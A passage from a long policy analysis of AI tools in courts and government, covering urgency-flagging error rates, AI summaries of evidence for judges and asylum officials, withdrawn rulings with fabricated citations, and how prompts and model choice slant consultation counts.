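Giving the tool to lawyers is a good idea, because they can fix a defect before it delays the case. They lose a few minutes when a flag is wrong. People who file for themselves are not in the pilot, so they learn of a defect only after the registry has found it.

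The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, published for comment in June 2026, would allow much wider use of AI. They class defect checks and case listing as administrative tasks. Officials would normally have to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but output from a purely administrative tool would need no prior verification if the court's AI secretariat certified the tool as reliable. The draft would also let AI prioritise the docket, with written approval and under the supervision of named officers. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the digital court* describes this as new ground for the court.

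The exemption makes sense for calculating fees, but less so for identifying defects and urgency, where an administrative mistake can make someone lose their case. Another clause bans undisclosed or unexplainable AI from any process that may materially affect a person's rights, and a judge could read it as covering these tools. It would be simpler to limit the exemption to tools whose mistakes cannot delay or stop a case.

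### Ten thousand filings, one hundred of them urgent

Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings, of which 100 are urgent. Its software catches 95% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged filings, or 16%, are urgent. The flags are still useful, since staff can find those 95 by reading 590 filings instead of 10,000. But after seeing about five false alarms for every urgent filing, staff may start to skim.

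As with theme mapping, overall accuracy is a poor guide: software that flagged nothing would score 99%, against 95% for this software.

The five missed filings matter most, and they are hard to find. If staff read 500 filings a day, starting with the flagged ones, they need about 19 more working days to read the rest. A missed filing would wait about two weeks on average, which is too long for a tenant who will lose her home within days.

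A manager might check the software by having someone read 300 random filings from the 9,410 it didn't flag. Each of the five missed filings has a 3.2% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of the five is about 0.968 to the fifth power, or 85%, so the check has only a 15% chance of finding even one. To raise that to 95%, staff would have to read about 4,200 filings.

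The manager therefore learns very little from a check that finds no missed urgent filings. Even if the software missed 50 of the 100 urgent filings, a random check of 300 filings would find none of those 50 about one time in five.

### Better ways to find missed urgent filings

Staff can plant test filings they know are urgent and count how many the software flags. With 100 of these, software that catches 95% would miss about five and software that catches half would miss about 50, so the test would clearly distinguish them. A random check is less useful because it mostly turns up ordinary filings, which don't test whether the software recognises urgency.

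The test's value depends on how closely the planted filings resemble real ones. If staff write them in tidy legal prose with "EMERGENCY" at the top, the test will show only that the software can detect that word. Old urgent filings with the names changed are better, especially ones that people missed at the time. The test filings should go through the same scanner as real post. Staff also need a private list of them so that they can withdraw them before a judge acts on one. The Indian draft provides for testing in an isolated copy of the court's systems, which is safer but may leave out the scanner and the front counter. No court appears to have published results from planted filings.

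A second, independent screen can find real people the software has missed, whereas planted filings only measure how often it fails. If a simple search for phrases such as "locks", "surgery" and "deported on" caught 80% of urgent filings and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, it would pick out 286 of the 9,410 unflagged filings, including four of the five misses. Staff would read slightly fewer filings than in the random check, which finds 0.16 misses on average.

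That calculation assumes that the search and the software miss different filings. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) gives some reason to expect this. It recommends combining a trained model with keyword matching to trace cases related to a precedent, because the model can recognise synonyms and keyword matching is unaffected by misleading patterns the model has learned. But the study concerned precedents, not urgency, and neither method can read a word that the scanner has garbled. A second language model would be a weaker screen if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

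The person who filed usually knows better than any software whether the matter is urgent. A court can ask on every form what will happen if nobody reads the filing soon, and on what date. Asking for an event and a date gives staff something to check and discourages the overuse that a bare "urgent" box would invite. If one in ten of the ordinary filers ticked such a box, staff would have 990 more filings to read.

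The court can also send each filer a receipt that shows how it classified the filing and gives a phone number to call if the classification is wrong. The tenant would then have a chance to correct the mistake before Thursday.

### Errors that fall on people without lawyers

People without lawyers are more likely to send a court something its software doesn't expect. They may write a letter instead of a motion, leave out the case number or put the urgent fact on the last page. Florida requires everyone except people who represent themselves to file electronically, according to the Duval County Clerk of Courts' *eFiling Information*. Many of the paper filings that software has to read from a scan will therefore come from them.

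They also get little help correcting mistakes. One court division in Palm Beach County holds them to the same rules as attorneys and cannot give them legal assistance, according to the Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *AN Divisional Instructions*. Someone who works shifts and doesn't understand a rejection notice may give up, while a lawyer can refile the same afternoon. The county clerk's office also uses AI to review applications for indigent status, which lets people who cannot afford court fees avoid paying them up front, so a mistake there would fall entirely on people with little money.

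This argument rests on how the systems work, and no court appears to have published error rates for people with and without lawyers. The gap may be smaller than it used to be. A current language model would probably interpret the tenant's letter far better than a classifier from 2018, if the scan is legible. Many people also now draft their filings with chatbots, which tend to produce the headings and phrases that courts expect.

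An overall score could hide a lower score for filings from people without lawyers. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers brought about 17% of US federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. Suppose they also sent 17 of the 100 urgent filings in the example, and four of the five that the software missed were theirs. The software's overall recall would still be 95%, but it would have caught 82 of the 83 urgent filings from lawyers (99%) and only 13 of the 17 from people without lawyers (76%).

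A court could measure the gap by planting pairs of filings that describe the same emergency, one a lawyer's typed motion and the other a handwritten letter. If the software flags 97 of 100 motions but 80 of 100 letters, the difference comes from the form, because the facts are the same. Staff could run the same pairs through the defect check.

Until a court has such figures, a person should read any filing from someone without a lawyer before the court rejects it. If 1,700 of the 10,000 filings came from people without lawyers and the software flagged 10% of those filings for rejection, staff could read all 170 in less than three hours at a minute each.

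## Summarising filings and evidence for judges

A motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial, may come with hundreds of pages of exhibits and deposition transcripts (records of witnesses answering lawyers' questions under oath before trial). A law clerk or research attorney usually condenses this material into a memo for the judge. The memo gives the history of the case, each side's arguments and the evidence for them, and often ends with a draft ruling.

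Some judges now use language models to help summarise filings and evidence. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds the filings into an AI tool before a hearing and gets back a timeline and the parties' claims, according to Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). His clerks would need 30 minutes to an hour to write the timeline. He said that for a motion in an age discrimination case, he would upload everything and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory.

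Using AI to write a timeline is safer than using it to list discriminatory remarks, because lawyers on both sides know the dates and will correct a wrong one at the hearing. If the tool misses a remark on page 340 of a transcript, the list still looks complete. A plaintiff's lawyer has probably quoted the worst remarks already, so the danger is greatest for a plaintiff without a lawyer.

### When a judge goes back to the record

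| Stage | What the judge may take from the summary | What would send the judge to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a hearing | The timeline and the issues | A date or claim that the two sides dispute |
| The hearing | Questions for the lawyers | A lawyer who objects that the evidence is different |
| Deciding | The evidence on each side | A fact that the result depends on |
| Writing the ruling | Background facts and quotations | A passage that the ruling quotes or cites |

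At every stage, the judge returns to the record because of something she has already read or heard. Nothing prompts her to check a page that the summary omits and no lawyer mentions. For those pages, and for background facts that nobody disputes, she relies on the summary instead of the record.

Suppose a motion comes with 800 pages of evidence and the memo cites 60 of them. A judge who follows every citation reads 7.5% of the evidence and knows the other 740 pages only through the memo and the lawyers. Legislative staff can list the clauses of a bill that a summary doesn't cite and read them all in an afternoon, but few courts could read 740 uncited pages for every motion.

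### What summaries of testimony lose

In an invented age discrimination case, a lawyer asks a warehouse supervisor whether the manager ever mentioned the plaintiff's age. The supervisor answers, "No. Well, not his age. He said we needed younger legs, but he said that about everyone." Forty pages later in the transcript, the supervisor says he was on leave the week the manager chose whom to dismiss.

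A model might summarise this as "The supervisor denied that the manager had mentioned the plaintiff's age." The sentence is close to the supervisor's first words, and a link to the page would appear to confirm it. But the summary omits the hesitation, the phrase "younger legs", and the later answer that casts doubt on how much he knew.

Transcription removes some signs of a witness's hesitation before a model processes the testimony. A transcript may preserve a false start, but it rarely shows that the witness paused for ten seconds or looked at his employer's lawyer. Contradictions usually remain in the transcript, but the two answers may be far apart. If the software splits a long transcript into batches, the model may never compare them. Even when the model has both answers, an instruction to write a clear account of the testimony makes it more likely to give only one version.

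This matters particularly for summary judgment, where the judge has to decide whether the parties genuinely disagree about a fact that could change the result. If they do, the case goes to trial, and she isn't supposed to choose between believable witnesses herself. A summary that merges two conflicting answers into one may remove the disagreement she is looking for.

It would be safer to instruct the model to quote every answer on a topic in order, with page and line numbers, and not to reconcile them. The result would be longer and duller, and the model could still miss an answer, but the judge would see the supervisor's own words.

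### The Learned Hand pilots

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI tool for judges in February 2026, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The tool, made by the startup Learned Hand, runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Under a contract worth about $314,000, six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys there have access and mainly use the tool to draft research memos, but not for tentative rulings.

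The Los Angeles judges must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*. The Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reports that the software links its output to the case file and checks each sentence of a draft order against the sources cited. Neither feature shows judges what a draft leaves out.

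Tentative rulings offer some protection against omissions. In California, the parties usually see these provisional decisions shortly before the hearing and can argue against them, so a lawyer can point out that the reasons leave out their best exhibit. But a research memo like those in Riverside normally stays inside the court, so nobody outside can object to it.

A Los Angeles court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. Decided motions are a good place to start because the court can compare the tool's drafts with the judges' rulings. It could publish that comparison without revealing anything about a pending case.

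#### Possible use in criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. It allows use on motions to suppress, which ask a court to exclude evidence from a trial, and on requests for relief after a conviction. According to a judge who attended a lunch in March, two senior criminal judges said there that the tool could help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences on grounds of racial bias. The court's chief executive and Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, both denied any plan to use the tool for these petitions. The court later confirmed that the contract permits this use.

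Riverside suggested that Klapper's criminal work focus on the cases with the most paperwork, such as challenges to death sentences. Summaries save the most time in these cases, but omissions are also hardest to find. Racial Justice Act petitions carry a different risk because they come directly from people in prison, and the court appoints a lawyer only after it finds that a petition has merit. If a summary left out the strongest fact before then, the petitioner might have no lawyer to notice.

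#### Whether the parties know

Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the tests. Their policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. Los Angeles judges have to edit every draft, so this requirement may never apply to a ruling that follows the pilot's rules. KFI AM 640 reports that under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't have to disclose it.

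Learned Hand told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published results. The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and neutral writing, but it hasn't explained how it will score the tool on them. Neither pilot appears to have produced public results since. Learned Hand said that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its software.

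### How many federal judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from a Northwestern University survey. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they studied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, 69 (62%) had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 25 (22%) did so daily or weekly.

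The sample was random, but only 22.3% of the judges responded, and they may not be representative. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which accounts only for chance. The 390 judges who didn't reply could change the result much more. If none of them used AI, the share of the whole sample using it would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where the true figure lies between them. One co-author, Judge Rodriguez, trains other judges to adopt these tools, although only the Northwestern researchers could see who had answered.

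When the survey asked what judges used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", although 15 of them had just reported using one of the tools. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Fewer than 10% chose summarising text or audio, and only two judges used AI to draft documents filed in cases. So at the end of 2025, most of the judges who replied were not getting case summaries directly from AI.

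Judges may have been getting AI summaries from their staff without knowing it, since some weren't sure whether people in their chambers used AI. A third of judges permitted its use, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

### A disclosed use and two withdrawn rulings

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents before him. The taxpayers in eleven linked appeals, over about £15 million in tax on offshore trusts, wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over more documents. McNall used a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat that is available to judges. He treated its summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research.

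Nobody appears to have identified a fault in the decision, and McNall's use of AI is known only because he disclosed it. He explained that the case suited AI because it was a procedural dispute he could decide on written arguments, without a hearing or witnesses, and without judging anyone's honesty. He listed five written submissions and their enclosures, a file small enough to check properly. But he did not describe how he checked the summaries or attach them to the decision, so readers have to rely on his assurance that they were accurate.

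Missing documents usually come to light because the other side already has them, as happened in this dispute. HMRC had gone through nine boxes and disclosed 417 documents, but the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were not on its list. This helped persuade McNall that the search had been inadequate.

Two American federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings in the same year after lawyers alerted them to errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities class action, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order in a challenge to state education policy. Wu reports that the errors across the two rulings included citations to cases that don't exist, false descriptions of a plaintiff's allegations and false quotations.

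According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Judge Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI and banned AI for research and drafting in his chambers. Judge Wingate blamed a law clerk. A ban works only if interns follow it, but a judge who compares each draft with the complaint would also catch mistakes made by an intern who ignores the ban.

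These were fabrications, and the lawyers had the case files and a reason to read every line. Courts can't always count on such close checking. One judge in the Northwestern survey, who had handled 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, did not expect to spot an invented quotation in a lawyer's brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified, though this account is second-hand and the tool is unidentified.

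### Asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The closest thing to a measured error rate for AI summaries of testimony comes from the Home Office, a government department rather than a court. Its officials interview asylum seekers and decide their claims. A tool called Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two pilot phases in 2024, in which officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

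Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials using the remaining summaries reviewed each transcript 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office reports this as a 32% saving, so a review took roughly 49 minutes instead of 72.

A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed inspection, but it can't show what happens when an official relies on a bad one, because the specialists had removed those. The 9% figure also combines false statements with omissions. Sargeant's (2026) review of the UK evidence, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, adds that the figures don't show whether errors were more common for particular nationalities, languages or types of case.

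After the first phase, 26 officials (43% of those who had used the tool) answered a survey. Most said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. The designers had left out page references to keep the pilot simple. Some officials reported that the tool saved them little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript to check anything.

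#### What changed when the tool went live

Caseworkers began using the tool operationally in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The sampled summaries had a higher error rate than those in the pilot. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its report draws on ministers' answers and official responses to information requests.

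Even at the pilot's error rate, 10,000 summaries would include 900 flawed ones. Checking 0.3% of the 10,000 means reading 30 summaries, which would catch about three of the flawed ones. In the pilot, specialists were meant to catch every flawed summary before it reached an official.

The minister Alex Norris stated in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. But according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), they do not have to check the summary against the transcript. An official who has just read the whole transcript should notice a serious mistake. If officials do read everything, they most likely save the 23 minutes by rereading less, since those in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. An error could then enter the decision when an official returns to the case and no longer remembers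 the interview well.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of extra risks when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language isn't English. A transcript of an interpreted interview records the interpreter's words, which the model then rephrases. For example, a claimant might describe a group of men with a term that covers both police and militia. If the interpreter chooses "soldiers" and the summary uses "the army", an official may reject the account because the army was not in that town.

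#### Other measurements

Courts have published nothing comparable. Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in use or development in the parts of the UK justice system she studied, and only seven had any public evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. She found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it.

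A 2024 Stanford study that Wu cites found mistakes in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then. The study also tested answers to legal questions, so it reveals little about summaries of testimony. A court could get a more useful figure by having two lawyers list the facts that mattered in each of 100 closed cases and counting how many of those facts appear in the AI summaries.

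### Judges' arguments for and against

The main argument for using AI is that it could reduce delay. Rodriguez timed himself writing 130 pages of factual findings and legal conclusions the usual way, then had an AI tool draft findings from the same public documents. He told Bloomberg Government that with AI, a checked ruling could have reached the parties in two months instead of ten. This is one judge's estimate from one case, but an extra eight months is a long time to wait for a judgment. The argument is stronger in courts where judges have no clerks, because the judge may otherwise have to read the material alone and in a hurry.

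Judges also value AI's help in reading and checking filings. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that his court's tool can check whether the law supports a party's filing. One federal judge in the Northwestern survey thought that analysing lawyers' filings was the best use of AI, and that deciphering handwritten ones would be "amazing". Suppose a brief cites page 212 of a transcript, where a witness said "the brakes were fine", but omits the words that followed, "in March, before the accident". If a tool flags the omission, the judge can confirm it in a minute. A false alarm takes her about as long to rule out. If the tool misses the omission, she is no worse off than she would be without it, provided that she still does her own reading.

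Sceptics doubt that judges will keep to that condition. One respondent wrote that nothing replaces reading the materials the parties submit. Another worried about missing a nuance they would have caught by doing the work themselves, and thought this more likely with AI than with human staff. Sargeant describes interviews in which 12 UK judges were open to AI summaries, but some feared that relying on them would erode judges' analytical skills, especially in the lower courts. Nobody has tested this yet, and a loss of skill could take years to show.

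Los Angeles County's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, argues that a draft ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, KFI AM 640 reports. He acknowledged that a clerk's draft has the same effect. The Consult trials gave some reason to suspect that the machine's theme labels similarly anchored the people who reviewed them. AI could make the problem more common because it produces drafts so easily that a judge could have one waiting in every case.

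Rodriguez avoids this by deciding before he asks for a draft. Judges in Shenzhen, China, also make an initial decision before a model writes the reasoning, according to a study that Sargeant reviews. The study warns that the model may select reasons that support what the judge has already decided. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes find that they can't justify the decision, and a fluent draft could remove that test.

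A judge could instead read the main evidence, reach a provisional view, and then ask the model for the passages that most undermine it, with page numbers. Sargeant reports that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, already uses Copilot to look for internal inconsistencies in draft judgments. Both uses take more of the judge's time than having a model write the memo, so they would do little to reduce the backlog.

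### Letting each party confirm the summary of its case

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute proceedings, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and each side can confirm or correct the summary before the system drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and makes the final award.

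Asking the parties to confirm a summary lets them point out omissions before anyone decides the case. By contrast, Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office does not tell asylum applicants about the AI or let them see and correct the summaries of their interviews. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries might breach data protection law.

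To adopt the arbitration model, a court would need a published rule, because a defendant has no choice about being in court, whereas parties to an arbitration have agreed to it, usually in a contract. The court would also have to keep the digest that the parties see separate from the clerk's confidential advice.

When witness testimony matters, both sides should comment on the summary of all the testimony, as well as confirming the summary of their own case. The warehouse supervisor's two answers might help one side and embarrass the other, but if neither side counts his testimony as part of its case, neither may check how it was summarised.

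The court would also have to make clear that a party who fails to correct the digest doesn't concede the point, and that the original evidence still counts. Otherwise, careful lawyers would object to every sentence. It would also help to limit corrections, for example by requiring each one to cite a page and add no more than fifty words, which is enough to supply a missing fact but too little to reargue the case.

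People without lawyers would benefit less. Suppose a summary omits ten of every hundred points that each side makes. If a lawyer notices eight of the ten and a person without a lawyer notices four, the side with the lawyer ends up missing two points and the other side six. Both sides are better off than before, but the one without a lawyer is now at a disadvantage. Court staff could reduce this disadvantage by going through the summary with anyone who has no lawyer. For asylum applicants, an official could read the summary back through an interpreter. If that took 20 minutes, it would use up most of the 23 minutes the tool saved, but the decision is serious enough to justify it.

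Telling people about AI summaries may also reduce their trust in the result. Sargeant describes an experiment in which 1,186 people in the UK read about a benefits tribunal. Among those told that AI had summarised the case papers, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of those who read about the usual process. A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya found no significant difference in how legitimate people considered judges who relied on a human clerk's legal analysis and those who relied on an AI clerk's. Both studies used imaginary cases, and people may react differently to their own. Researchers could repeat the UK experiment with a third group told that each party had corrected the summary before the judge saw it.

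## Framing bias: how instructions and categories shape a summary

A party that reads a summary of its own case can supply a missing fact more easily than it can object to the emphasis. In the hypothetical consultation on delivery vehicles, where 60 shopkeepers opposed the ban and 37 residents welcomed it, a summary could be slanted in five places even if every statement in it were true.

| Where the slant enters | What it could do to the summary |
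|---|---|
| The instruction | "Describe the benefits and any concerns" presents support as fact and opposition as worry |
| The list of categories | Shopkeepers get one heading, "cost", while residents get "health", "noise" and "safety" |
| The order of points | Residents come first and shopkeepers come last |
| The choice of words | Residents "explained" and shopkeepers "claimed" |
| The model | It tends to write more warmly about clean air than about deliveries |

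Anyone who obtains the instruction and the list of categories can inspect them, and a careful reader can notice the summary's order and wording. A model's tendencies are harder to spot, and usually show only when someone compares the summary with another model's or changes the input and runs the same model again.

### Four models and one set of comments

*When Models Disagree* provides the best evidence on how much the choice of model matters. It used 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to decide whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and to name its main argument in a word or two. They repeated this with five differently worded prompts.

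The four models identified a comment's stance with an average accuracy of 92.7% to 95.6%, measured against 150 comments labelled by people, and rewording the prompt made little difference. But their labels for both stance and main theme matched on only 18 of the 1,260 comments (1.4%), even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings.

In one comment, a convenience store worker objected to keeping a fixed number of items on display because perishable food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled it as a burden on small stores, Gemini as wasted inventory, and the other two models as an impact on small business. All of these are fair readings, but they suggest different remedies. An official who reads "small business" may consider exempting small shops, while one who reads "waste" may consider relaxing the display rule for fresh food.

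The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same comments and ran each model ten times.

| How the four models compared | Free to name the theme | With the expert list |
|---|---|---|
| Same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Different stances | 6.3% | 8.7% |

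Agreement was bound to rise with a shared list, since the models had used between 137 and 237 different themes on average when they could choose freely. The paper argues that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. This is only partly fair, because a shared list is also meant to remove differences that are only in vocabulary. The stronger evidence is how often each model picked the same category as people did: 70% of the time for Gemini, 63% for GPT-5.4, 55% for Llama and 41% for Mistral. Gemini and Mistral must therefore have chosen different categories for at least 29% of the comments scored.

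#### Why a good stance score can hide this

Mistral had the highest stance accuracy in the first round and the lowest theme accuracy in the second. An agency that chose among the four models based on stance accuracy would have chosen the one that was worst at sorting arguments by theme.

Identifying a letter's stance is easier than identifying its main argument, because there are only two possible stances and many people state theirs outright. A letter that makes four arguments may have no obvious main one. But officials need the arguments to decide how to change a rule, so they learn little from "95% accurate on stance" about the part of the summary they will use most.

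The choice of model also affected the themes more than the wording of the prompt did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two sets of theme labels averaged 0.13 when one model answered two versions of the prompt, and 0.03 when two models answered. Both figures are low partly because the measure counts only identical labels, so "food access" and "access to food" don't match. The five prompts asked for the same thing in different words, so the result doesn't show that the choice of model matters more than differences in the substance of the instructions.

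In a smaller test, one person and the four models labelled 40 comments separately, then could revise their labels after seeing each other's. The person changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched a theme that a model had already named, and nine introduced a theme that no model had named in the first round. In one case, a quotation that a model had picked out convinced the person that the original label, about the health of less affluent people, was too narrow. The researchers didn't judge whether the changes were improvements, so the models may have helped the person, or the person may have deferred to them.

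The study covers only one set of comments, which is technical and rather repetitive. People might state their arguments more plainly on a controversial bill. The 150 human labels reflect one reading, so a model that chose a different but defensible theme counted as wrong. Newer models may also agree with each other more often.

### The prompts behind a New Zealand count

New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Bill shows what an instruction can look like in a real consultation. The proposal would write principles of good regulation into law and set up a board to consider whether existing regulation followed them. The minister behind it, David Seymour, consulted the public before introducing the Bill. The Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025) gives the final count:

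| Stance | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 20,108 | 88.1% |
| Partially support | 39 | 0.2% |
| Support | 37 | 0.2% |
| Unclear | 2,637 | 11.6% |
| Total | 22,821 | |

Public Voice, the firm that ran the language model, had told officials it would not share its prompts outside the project team. The ministry published two of them anyway in July 2025, in response to a freedom of information request (Ministry for Regulation's *Official information request* (2025)).

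The first prompt describes "support" in four lines, the first of which is explicit endorsement or strong praise of the Bill as a whole. It describes "oppose" in five lines, then lists 17 more situations that count as opposition, several of which repeat each other. They include rejecting one core component, criticising the Bill for putting property rights ahead of the environment and Māori rights, and calling it a tool for a hidden agenda. Another is backing the submissions of two named critics, Jane Kelsey and Jonathan Boston, or of the Public Service Association, a trade union. The prompt has no equivalent rule for people who back a named supporter's submission.

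Some of the criteria also conflict. A person who rejects the proposed board but gives no view on the rest of the Bill fits both "oppose", because they reject a key component, and "unclear", because they disagree with part of the Bill without opposing all of it. "Unless clause 4 goes, I don't want this Bill" counts as opposition, while "I want this Bill once clause 4 goes" counts as partial support, although both people want the same change.

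Recording the change that each person wants would avoid this problem. RNZ reports that Xinyu Fu's pilot with Hamilton City Council used ChatGPT to extract the decisions people sought, along with their stance, reasons, sentiment and topics.

The second prompt normally treats a "yes" to question 33 of the online form as support and a "no" as opposition, which treats the two sides equally. But a submission that contains only a remark such as "regulation is fine, nothing needs to change" counts as opposition, while dissatisfaction with current regulation isn't enough to count as support. A "yes" from someone who thinks the current system works well counts as only partial support, but the prompt has no matching rule for a "no" from someone who thinks it works badly.

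Both prompts are labelled for the online form and refer to its questions. The release contains no prompt labelled for emails, which made up 16,101 (71%) of the submissions.

#### Whether the rules were unfair

A lopsided set of rules can still classify people correctly. Someone who endorses a well-known critic's submission almost certainly opposes the Bill. Someone who is satisfied with current regulation has a reason to reject a new law about it, whereas someone who is dissatisfied may want a completely different law. The list of rules for identifying opposition may also be long because most submissions were opposed. When nearly nine in ten are, most of the mistakes staff find while refining a prompt will probably involve opponents whom the model marked as unclear, and staff may add a rule to fix each one. The ministry also had no obvious motive to exaggerate opposition, since it was working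 for the minister who proposed the Bill.

Adding rules for one side mainly corrects mistakes about that side. If a supporter wrote only "I agree with the submission from my industry association", the model had no rule to apply and might well have chosen "unclear".

#### What the manual checks could find

The ministry described its method in another reply, from August (Ministry for Regulation's *Official information request* (2025)). Staff classified a random sample of 197 emails by hand, deliberately including more of those that the model had not marked as opposed. They refined the model until its answers closely matched theirs, then ran it on all the emails. When it chose "partial support", staff agreed only about half the time, so they classified all of those emails by hand.

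Two people classified the 567 online form submissions that the model had not marked as "oppose", along with 100 that it had marked as "oppose". After refining the model, staff also classified the remaining submissions that it had marked as support or partial support.

This is more checking than many institutions do, but the ministry measured the model's agreement on the same 197 emails it had used to refine the model. A fresh sample would have given a fairer score.

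The other weakness is that staff checked the "oppose" labels much less than the others. The model initially gave that label to about 6,150 online submissions, and staff checked 100 of them. Even if all 100 were right, the error rate could still have been 3%, because a sample of 100 would then contain no mistakes about one time in 20. That rate would mean about 185 mislabelled submissions, more than twice the 76 that the ministry counted as full or partial support in the whole consultation.

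Such errors would not change the main finding. If 3% of the "oppose" labels were wrong, opposition would fall from 88.1% to 85.5%. The count of supporters is much less reliable. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), a briefing for the minister, gives the count as 100 in February. It fell to 76 after further checks, although the total number of submissions rose by 265. A difference of 24 submissions would not change anyone's decision about this Bill, but in a closely divided consultation, a similarly unreliable count could change which side appears to be ahead.

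#### Running the count again with symmetrical rules

The ministry could settle the question by rerunning the classification with criteria that treat both sides alike, and publishing the difference. Simply reversing every rule would not work, because "dissatisfied with current regulation" is a poor reason to label someone a supporter. It would be better to run two versions:

1. In the strict version, a submission counts as support or opposition only if the writer explicitly wants the Bill to pass or to fail.
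2. In the broad version, the model may infer a stance from the writer's arguments, and endorsing a named supporter counts in the same way as endorsing a named critic.

Suppose opposition was 80% in the strict version and 88% in the broad one. Readers would then know that eight percentage points depended on inference, and the ministry could have people read a sample of the submissions whose labels changed. Readers can't learn this from the February and final counts, because the ministry hasn't published what the refinements changed.

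#### Six reasons on each side

The executive summary of the ministry's report lists six common reasons for opposing the Bill and six for supporting it. On their own, the lists make opinion look evenly divided. The true numbers appear just above them, and the main text spends about seven pages on the opponents' reasons and three on the supporters', so it would be unfair to call the report misleading. But if staff copied only the lists into a one-page briefing, the briefing would be seriously slanted, even with the wording unchanged.

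Equal space makes sense if members want to compare arguments, and proportional space if they want to know how many people hold each view. A heading such as "Arguments on each side, regardless of how many people made them" would prevent members from mistaking equal space for equal support.

The reasons also came from a different group of submissions than the totals did. Staff found them by reading 939 submissions by hand, choosing those from organisations and iwi or hapū (Māori tribes and subtribes), plus any others over 10,000 characters. Officials explained in a June reply that these were likely to contain more detail, and said they were confident that the whole analysis captured the full range of views (Ministry for Regulation, *Official information request*, 2025). Organisations, iwi and hapū made up almost half of the hand-read submissions but only 2% of the total. Full or partial support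 for the Bill was also much higher among organisations (5.4%) than among individuals (0.25%).

### Slant that comes from the model

Even with neutral instructions, a model may describe similar people differently. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made copies that changed only the person's gender, and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

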